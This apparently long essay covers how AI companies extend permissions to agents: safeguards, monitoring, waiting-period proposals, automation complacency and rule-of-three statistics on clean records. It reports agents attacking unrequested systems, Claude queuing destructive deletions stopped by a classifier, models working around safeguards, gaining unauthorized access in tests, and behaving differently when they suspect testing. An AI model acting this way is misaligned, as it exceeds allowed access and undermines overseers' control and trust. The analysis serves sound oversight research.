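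The conditions for the first three steps mostly concern the agent's ability and the company's safeguards. Evidence about the agent's aims becomes essential only at step 4, where the agent could do irreversible damage. The ladder lets the company get a great deal of useful work done before it has to trust the agent, but it still needs that trust at step 4.

A higher step also requires much better safeguards than the one below. If an uncaught attempt does twenty times as much harm at step 3 as at step 2, the company must let through only a twentieth as many attempts to keep expected harm the same. With monitoring and review alone, that means raising *d* from 0.99 to 0.9995. It would be very hard to show that any safeguard works that well, so in practice the company would also limit the number of tasks at step 3, or keep *h* down by making changes easy to undo.

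For step 4 the company would need a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries, where the argument covers a system's use in a particular context. A safety case for an agent at step 2 would therefore not cover the same agent at step 4. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases, because each new level of capability makes AI systems more complex in ways that are hard to foresee. By that account, no company could yet fully meet the condition for step 4.

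The evidence applies to one version of a model behind one set of safeguards. If the company changes either, it should return the agent to a lower level of trust and repeat the tests, which is practical because testing a model is fast.

It should be easier to move an agent down than up. Moving up requires people to weigh evidence. Stix and colleagues propose that each company set up a board to oversee decisions about internal deployment, which would keep the choice away from the team that wants the agent's help. Moving down can be automatic. OpenAI now stops a training job when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An agent can also move back up, as when OpenAI paused a model's internal use and later restored limited access.

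OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a related scheme with three stages. The company contains models during research, tests and monitors them during internal deployment, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. These stages follow a model from research to release, so an agent that only suggests code and one that directs other agents could both be at the internal stage, whereas the ladder distinguishes between them.

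### Lessons from insider risk

Governments and companies have long had to give people access they could abuse. Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they think the definition also works for AI. They divide protection into pre-trust measures (such as vetting an applicant), in-trust measures (such as monitoring an employee), and foundations (such as good governance and a culture that takes security seriously).

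Most in-trust measures have a close equivalent for AI. An organization can restrict a model's access, stop data from leaving, monitor activity and investigate warnings, much as it does with staff. Decommissioning replaces disciplinary action. Vetting carries over less well because a model has no identity documents or job history to check. The nearest equivalents are testing the model before deployment and examining its training data. Methods that limit access or detect harm therefore transfer better than those that depend on judging character. This favors the view that companies should rely on safeguards, though Martin and Mercer note that an organization with enough resources might evaluate a model in a day, far faster than it could assess a person.

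Vetting is not enough for people either. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became harmful after joining their organization, rather than joining with hostile intentions. The US government therefore keeps vetting its cleared staff and monitors what users do on classified networks. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) recommend that the government treat AI models in sensitive posts the same way. It would test models in the conditions of their intended use, monitor them continuously, and list the behaviors that disqualify a model from access. If a model showed one of these behaviors, officials would contain it, revoke its authority and hold a formal review, which closely resembles a move down the ladder.

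Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. The comparison is more convincing for the harms, such as leaks, theft and sabotage, than for the remedies. A company that suspends a model may have to stop every copy at once, which is much more disruptive than giving a suspended analyst's work to a colleague. Companies also have to depend more on technical safeguards because they can't rely on the threat of punishment.

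Evidence that safeguards work against human insiders is also limited. Martin and Mercer concede that many personnel security practices have only a limited basis in evidence, and that organizations underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence for it as evidence that it isn't happening. Edward Snowden, whose case they cite, expanded his access to US government systems well beyond his initial access. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, had authorized access to the counterintelligence secrets he passed to a foreign power. The value of *d* for human insiders is unknown because undetected insiders can't be counted.

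Insider-risk programs do have a common standard, which the ladder lacks. The US government judges people who need access to classified information against a shared set of guidelines, so a manager who badly wants to fill a post has less freedom to lower the standard. An AI company that adopted a permission ladder would set its own conditions and could loosen them when a model it needed failed to meet them.

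## The view that companies need outside limits

People who want outside limits expect competition to weaken both earned trust and safeguards, because each takes time that a competitor might not spend.

### Why one company's caution may not last

If every AI company waits 60 days before assigning important research to a new model, they all finish later but in the same order. A company that waits alone falls 60 days behind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A manager who believes the danger is real could therefore support a wait for every company but refuse to wait alone.

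Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the difference to investor pressure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop, says the wait is shorter because Amodei won't accept the longer one without guarantees from competitors. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it. But if the person who proposed the longer wait won't impose it on his own company, less cautious companies probably won't adopt it either.

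A careful company also can't protect the public from a careless one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discussed the Hugging Face breach, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He warned that a more capable but equally misaligned group could have caused catastrophic damage. Other companies' safeguards would do little to prevent such damage.

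Amodei, who now wants legislation, also gives the main reason to think voluntary action can spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This "race to the top", as he calls it, probably works best for practices that help a company hire, and a long wait before using its best model for research hurts a company much more than those practices do.

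### What the November proposals would require

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for companies building frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training such a model or deploying it internally, and it would have to publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or organizations they license would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, training run or internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

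The power to block internal work matters most for delegation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had called in June for blocking or reversing the release of models that failed safety standards. A rule about releases would not stop a company from giving an unreleased model access to its research systems. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects disputes over which models to block because risk assessment is still immature. Lifland still prefers a power to block models to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

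The waiting period would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. For the first 60 to 90 days, the developer could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

### How a wait restores time for observation

Without such a rule, a new model can start helping to build its successor as soon as it is ready. A 60-day wait would require the company to continue that research with an older model. Meanwhile, the company could give the new model other work, such as fixing security flaws or serving customers, and watch how it behaves. Like an employee's probation, the wait would give any model covered by the rule at least two months of history before it worked on a successor's capabilities.

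A fault that shows up about ten times a month across all copies of a model should appear about twenty times in 60 days and five times in 14, so even Anthropic's shorter 14-day wait could expose fairly common faults. The extra weeks matter more because they give people time to investigate alerts, retest the monitoring with the new model and repair what they find.

The wait is less effective at slowing AI development. Each model starts research 60 days later, but it also continues 60 days longer, until its successor has finished waiting. Research never stops, and the model doing it is only slightly behind the best one available. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Lifland estimates the delay to two earlier milestones: the full automation of AI research and the automation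 of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. If companies had to wait only after large improvements, the delay would presumably be shorter.

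Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because models are now capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong and how to fix it. By these estimates, the initial wait would provide much less time, so the case for waiting depends more on what a company can learn about each model before using it for research than on how much the wait delays AI overall.

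### Shared thresholds and pressure from employees

A waiting period ends on a fixed date even if the company has learned nothing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits that depend on capability instead. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Companies would then need better safeguards before moving to more capable models. Someone would still have to decide whether a company had reached the milestone.

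To compare models, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. For a text of *n* tokens, which are words or parts of words,

**loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ**

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measurement in another form, *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction, so a shared limit would be a value that companies agreed not to go below until their oversight had improved.

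Employees had asked for action before either company made these proposals. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people working at frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, or deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They requested the means to control the pace, so people who disagreed about when to slow down could still sign the letter.

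In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged employees who prioritize safety to leave the leading companies. Their leaving would put pressure on the companies without a new law, but it could also remove the people most likely to investigate an alert or object to a risky deployment. The advice makes most sense if those people can't change much from inside. People also debate whether companies should stop on their own and raise public awareness, whatever their competitors do. Häggström thinks they should, because a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to avoid it.

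### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Sacks argues that companies worried about their own technology can slow down without the government's permission (Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, instead of requiring official approval (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also thinks people exaggerate the danger, and told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

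Some suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A rule that slows everyone could help the leader keep its lead. Assessments and audits also cost small companies proportionately more than large ones.

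However, Amodei's proposals include terms that a company seeking protection would usually avoid. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can generally exceed, and he says that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that liability is necessary but insufficient. Liability does little to restrain internal deployment, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Sacks is right that companies can slow down voluntarily. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But a short delay doesn't show that a company could sustain a much longer one while competitors continued.

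Antitrust law restricts competitors from making agreements that reduce competition, and a joint promise to hold back better products could look like one. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a demand that AI companies stop pretending they need an exemption "so you can form a cartel". Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

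A law that requires every company to wait would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Pachocki's plan might also reduce the legal risk, since each company could adopt the limits on its own. But a company could also drop a limit on its own, so competitors would have less assurance than under a deal.

### The difficulty of choosing a threshold

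Any threshold needs a measurement people can agree on, and Anthropic's experience shows how hard this is. One threshold in its safety policy concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company declared it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, but a regulator would need to know which one triggers the rule.

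Pretraining loss is more precise, but it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. Companies would also need to test on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. Even the waiting period needs a definition of "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could divide one large improvement into several small ones.

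Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the resources for research instead. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and companies would move some of it from capabilities research to safety research or serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. This approach avoids having to decide exactly when a model becomes dangerous. Auditors would still have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which is hard when the same experiment contributes to both.

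A threshold could also be too strict and delay useful AI or help a foreign competitor. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that regulating too little would do far more harm than regulating too much. Only someone who already thinks the danger is very large would find this persuasive. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they learn from American models and could steal American methods. This would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, but Lifland still thinks that reducing risk to a very low level would probably require an international agreement.

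### Whether limits would make safeguards sufficient

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three things that safe development needs: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities. Amodei and Pachocki want restraint so that safety progress and risk evaluation can catch up. They expect that companies with enough time and common rules will build safeguards good enough to justify continuing. Amodei rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

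Others doubt that companies could show that a dangerous model is safe, even with more time for testing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety case for such a model, even in theory. If auditors had to approve models anyway, pressure to continue could lead them to officially approve dangerous work. Westover calls this a form of regulatory capture, so people who don't think the risks are exaggerated worry about it too.

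Westover prefers limits that don't depend on judging whether each model is safe, such as barring companies from using any model made in the previous six months for AI research. Lifland also supports a waiting period, but thinks making risk very small would take many years of slower development. He favors a pause as soon as possible. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that careful operation will be enough for superintelligence.

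The two groups can therefore support the same waiting period but disagree about what should happen when it ends. If a model behaved well for 90 days and its safeguards passed their tests, Amodei's proposal would generally let it start work on its successor. Someone who shares Westover's doubts would still want a limit on that work, because neither result would show that the model was safe.

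## How quickly AI companies have widened delegation

A compulsory waiting period would add little if AI companies already extended trust to their models slowly. Anthropic has published the most detail about its own staff. Many of its engineers started cautiously in 2025, but by spring 2026 its AI model, Claude, was writing most of the company's code.

### A cautious start at Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August of that year, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They usually worked alongside Claude and checked its output, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences.

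Many staff described moving from simple tasks to complex ones. One began with basic questions about a programming language and ended up using Claude Code for all their coding. Staff mostly handed over work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring. They kept high-level design for themselves, although they expected this to change as models improved. Managers delegate to new employees in much the same way.

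Another engineer compared the process to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute. This engineer first asked Claude for database queries they didn't know how to write, not for code in a language they knew. A supervisor would normally do the opposite and start a new hire on work that the supervisor can easily judge. Some of the engineers preferred to delegate familiar work for that reason, but others first delegated the tasks where they most needed help, which were also the hardest for them to check.

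In the transcripts, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 actions in February 2025 to 21.2 in August. The average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1 over the same period. Design and planning, which staff said they mostly kept for themselves, grew from 1.0% to 9.9% of use.

The survey answers are weaker evidence than the transcripts because they were not anonymous, keen users were probably more likely to respond, and people had to remember how they had worked a year earlier. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers about delegation in bands of 20 percentage points, so people who could hand over 1% and 19% of their work would have chosen the same answer. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether "fully delegate" allowed a quick check at the end.

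### How users loosened their approval

Anthropic's next study, from February 2026, covered Claude Code users in general, not just its own staff. Claude Code then asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users gave full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

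Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users approve every step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something looks wrong. The rise is the study's best evidence that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention. However, the number of interruptions doesn't show how many problems users missed, and interrupting is too late once Claude has done something irreversible.

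Anthropic saw the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust" but acknowledged that some users may always have wanted Claude to be more independent and only needed time to change a cautious default (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reproduced by The Greek Courier, 2026). Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. The approval data covered only users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so even the most experienced had used the product for about five months at most.

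### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Amodei has cited a figure of roughly 90%, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80% in spring 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

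These percentages are not directly comparable, since Anthropic counts merged lines, Google counts new code and Brockman gave a rough estimate. A survey of programmers elsewhere, cited in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), used another measure. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

A more basic problem is that the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much of it people checked. An engineer could have an agent write every line and still read each one before accepting it. Google says its developers review the code that AI generates. The 20% that Anthropic's staff could fully delegate in August 2025 and the 80% of code that Claude wrote by May 2026 therefore measure different things, and don't show that delegation quadrupled. Counting lines also gives a thousand lines of routine tests far more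 weight than a three-line change that could ruin a training run.

Other figures from Anthropic are better evidence that staff delegate more. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Over the preceding year, staff had also corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often. They probably did not examine all the additional code as closely as before, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

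Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates how much more value its staff produce. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks this estimate was also somewhat too high, partly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

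### From engineers to lawyers

OpenAI has published more about its staff's use of agents than about how much of its code AI writes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how much text OpenAI's staff generated with Codex, its agent, and with ChatGPT, its chatbot. Engineers switched to Codex first, and fairly gradually. They used it to generate most of their AI-generated text by December 2025 and more than 90% by March 2026.

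Other departments switched much faster. Codex's share of AI use in functions such as legal and recruiting rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, then to about 75% within a month. During this period the company was promoting Codex internally, with training sessions and regular feedback.

An internal campaign and the example of colleagues explain a jump of 55 percentage points in a month better than anything the lawyers could have learned about Codex's reliability in that time. If each department had learned to trust Codex from its own experience, the lawyers should have taken about as long as the engineers. They may have moved faster because the product had improved and colleagues could show them how to use it, but an agent's success with code is little evidence of how well it reads a contract.

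A high share for Codex means that staff preferred an agent to a chatbot, but they could still have supervised it closely. Across all users, about 40% of exchanges with Codex in one week of June 2026 involved no outside tool, so some were probably ordinary conversation. The Next Web points out that no independent party has verified the figures, and that heavy use inside a company that sells the product is not the same as organic demand.

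Meta went beyond encouraging its engineers to code with AI and set targets. According to The Week's *How aggressive is Mark Zuckerberg's AI-native push for Meta* (2026), leaked documents show that one division wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI to write more than 75% of their committed code (code saved to a project's records). Another division, which works on AI models and infrastructure, aimed for AI to assist with 50% to 80% of coding by February 2026, though Meta said it was not tracking this goal with metrics.

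Meta had some evidence that agents were useful. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reports that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mainly because of coding agents. But a usage target is a poor way to build trust, because it gives engineers a reason to use an agent even on tasks where they distrust its work. The resulting rise in use looks like growing confidence. Meta also considered cutting many teams by 60%, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The plan assumed that AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before.

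### Telling trust from complacency

Delegation has clearly grown much faster inside these companies than the normal-technology view expects for society as a whole, where it predicts a process lasting decades. The speed alone doesn't show that staff were careless. They could have built ordinary trust in the agents' ability, only faster, since someone who starts five sessions a day watches an agent attempt several hundred tasks in a few months, more than many managers see from a new employee in years. Staff could also have stopped checking because it was tedious and nothing had visibly gone wrong.

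Researchers who study how people work with machines call the second pattern automation complacency, in which people check an automated system too little because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults. The volunteers missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did not have this difficulty when watching the system was their only job. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this and later research, concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and does not go away with simple practice.

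The heaviest delegators work under these conditions. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents running at once at some point in a single week. Those at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day. Someone at that level who spent ten hours a day watching agents one at a time would see only about a seventh of the work.

A fall in corrections can come from either cause. If *f* is the share of sessions in which the agent makes a serious mistake and *c* is the share of those mistakes that people catch, then

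**corrections = f × c**

**missed mistakes = f × (1 − c)**

Suppose that an agent makes serious mistakes in 25 of every 100 sessions and staff catch 80% of them, correcting 20 and missing 5. Some months later, they correct only 10 per 100 sessions. If the agent now makes half as many mistakes and staff still catch 80%, they miss 2.5. If the agent is no better and staff catch only 40%, they miss 15. A company that counts only corrections would see the same apparent improvement in both cases. To tell them apart, it would have to count the mistakes that surface later, such as faults in finished software, or have someone recheck a random sample of accepted work.

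Anthropic's main measure of Claude's success at work has this weakness. A session counts as successful if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Some of that increase could come from users paying less attention, but Claude has also improved on tests that don't depend on people catching mistakes. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a piece of training code that must still pass fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. So *f* has probably fallen a great deal on many tasks, even if *c* has fallen too.

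Model changes offer another way to tell trust from habit. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust well calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Staff with well-calibrated trust would check hard tasks more than easy ones, and would check more carefully for a while after a new model arrived or a serious mistake occurred, while staff acting out of habit would carry on as before. Between August 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's staff worked with at least five new models, and the rate at which they stepped in kept falling. That trend is too coarse to show whether they checked more just after each release, but a company could find out by comparing how much people checked in the weeks before and after.

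The most direct way to test whether people notice a mistake is to plant one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. After fifty harmless requests, they had some reason to expect another, but anyone who had read the command would still have had reason to refuse it.

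Fatigue is only part of the explanation, since most testers missed the command even early on. They also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic's staff might do better. The company also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, since it was promoting an alternative. But there is similar evidence from ordinary use, where users approve 97% of requests to take an individual action but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Most individual actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The contrast does suggest that people look more carefully at decisions that seem to deserve it, which is sensible but could lead them to approve a dangerous request that looks routine.

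Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default for many customers in August 2026. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or hard to reverse. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Auto mode is also the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic, so staff approve each action only if they choose to. On Simon Willison's blog, a member of the Claude Code team says of approving actions manually, "I don’t even remember pressing yes and allow."

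Anthropic took this last step because it concluded that human approval was a weak safeguard, rather than out of earned trust or habit. It replaced approval with another control measure, as advocates of using safeguards in place of trust would recommend. Claude still needed a safeguard. In one long session at the company, it tried to shut down processes on a large scale and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips, but the classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

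## What a clean record or a passed test can show

Most tasks that agents do inside AI companies end without an incident like the deletions Claude queued at Anthropic. A team that wants to move an agent to a higher permission tier can cite those tasks and the tests the agent has passed. Either can help justify more access, but people can easily read too much into them. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how much evidence a clean record provides.

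### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of doing something harmful in each task, independent of its other tasks. Its chance of completing one task without harm is 1 − *p*, so its chance of completing *n* tasks without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A company that has watched *n* harmless tasks can't conclude that *p* is zero, because a low rate would usually produce the same record. It can ask how high *p* would have to be for such a clean record to be surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5% chance:

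**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

**n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent tasks without a failure. For 30,000 tasks, the bound is 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out a rate just below the bound. If copies of the agent then did a million tasks a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 harmful acts a month.

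Real failure rates can be about this low. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the responses the company monitored. In the cases Anthropic found, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a team that watched 10,000 responses would have a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

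A company needs a much longer record to rule out rarer failures. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in a million takes three million clean tasks. If the company sees one failure in *n* tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and after three failures it is about 7.8/*n*.

A record also includes only the failures that somebody noticed. If people and monitors notice a share *c* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*c* × *n*). If *c* is 40%, 30,000 tasks with no recorded failures support a bound of only 1 in 4,000.

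Anthropic's cybersecurity tests looked cleaner than they were. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out that Anthropic noticed the incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests.

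The review covered 141,006 test runs, so the three known incidents are a rate of about 1 in 47,000, with an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000. But in a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks which models, dates and kinds of test the total covers, and whether there were other incidents. Without those answers, nobody can turn the ratio into a failure rate for any particular model. The models were also taking security tests without their usual safeguards, so the ratio is of little use for estimating how often they would do harm while writing ordinary code.

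### Where the calculation fails

The rule depends on future tasks resembling past ones, but a promotion deliberately changes the tasks. An agent that has run 30,000 small experiments in isolation has no record of editing code that other teams depend on. The company can build part of that record by having the agent draft such edits while a person decides whether to apply each one. This shows whether the agent can do the work, but not what it would do if it could apply the edits without approval.

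The tasks may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 30,000 tasks consist of 300 different jobs, each repeated 100 times, and the agent either always or never fails at a given job. The company has then made 300 observations, and the upper bound is 1%.

Running many copies of one model makes this problem worse. The copies may share a fault that does nothing until conditions change, for example when staff give them a new tool or rewrite their instructions. They could then all fail on the same day. For a fault like that, a clean month from 10,000 copies working under the same conditions is closer to one observation than to 10,000.

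Behavior that differs under observation is harder to deal with, because collecting more data under observation doesn't help. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested, which moderately affected its behavior, mainly its willingness to go along with misuse. The company didn't think this effect was hiding important problems. A model can also claim to be in a test when it isn't. Anthropic reports that in one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

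When a company switches to a new model, it has to restart its count of tasks completed without a failure. This adds little delay if the company only wants to rule out fairly common failures, since copies doing a million tasks a month complete the 30,000 needed in less than a day. Ruling out rare failures could take three million tasks, which would take the copies three months, and by then the company may be about to replace the model. The restart therefore matters most for rare failures, which include most of the ones that would be irreversible.

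### How much of an earlier model's record counts

A company can avoid starting from nothing if it gives a new model some credit for its predecessor's record. If neither model has failed, a simple way to do this is

**p ≈ 3/(n_new + w × n_old)**

where *w* is a weight between 0, for an irrelevant record, and 1, for a record as good as the new model's own. Suppose that the old model completed 300,000 clean tasks and the new one has completed 10,000. With *w* at 0, the upper bound is about 1 in 3,300. With *w* at 0.1 it is about 1 in 13,000, and with *w* at 1 it is about 1 in 100,000. The choice of *w* therefore makes far more difference than anything the new model has done so far, and nobody knows how to measure it.

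Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains when the company thinks experience with an earlier model can reasonably carry over to a new one. The earlier model must have had similar training and not been dramatically less capable, and experience with it must have produced no significant warning signs even though people inside and outside the company were looking for them. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was close enough to Opus 4.5 to meet these conditions, but said the argument would not automatically apply to future models. Even without a big change in training or capability, someone could tamper with the training data and change a model's aims.

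The argument weakened within two months. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, gave the earlier record less weight, in effect lowering *w*, because Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors.

Anthropic's reasoning also depends on its belief that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not reliably hide misaligned goals across so much use, so their clean records are probably genuine. If similar training produces similar aims, a newer model probably has no such goals either. But as models get better at hiding things, a company has more reason to rely on the records of its older models, which resemble the new one less and less.

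A sensible company would weigh an old model's record differently for different failures. The record should count for a lot if the fault comes from a tool or training method that hasn't changed, but for nothing if the old model was incapable of the harmful act. If a model never got out of an isolated environment because it didn't know how, its record is no evidence of whether a successor that does know how would try.

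### How Anthropic combines its evidence

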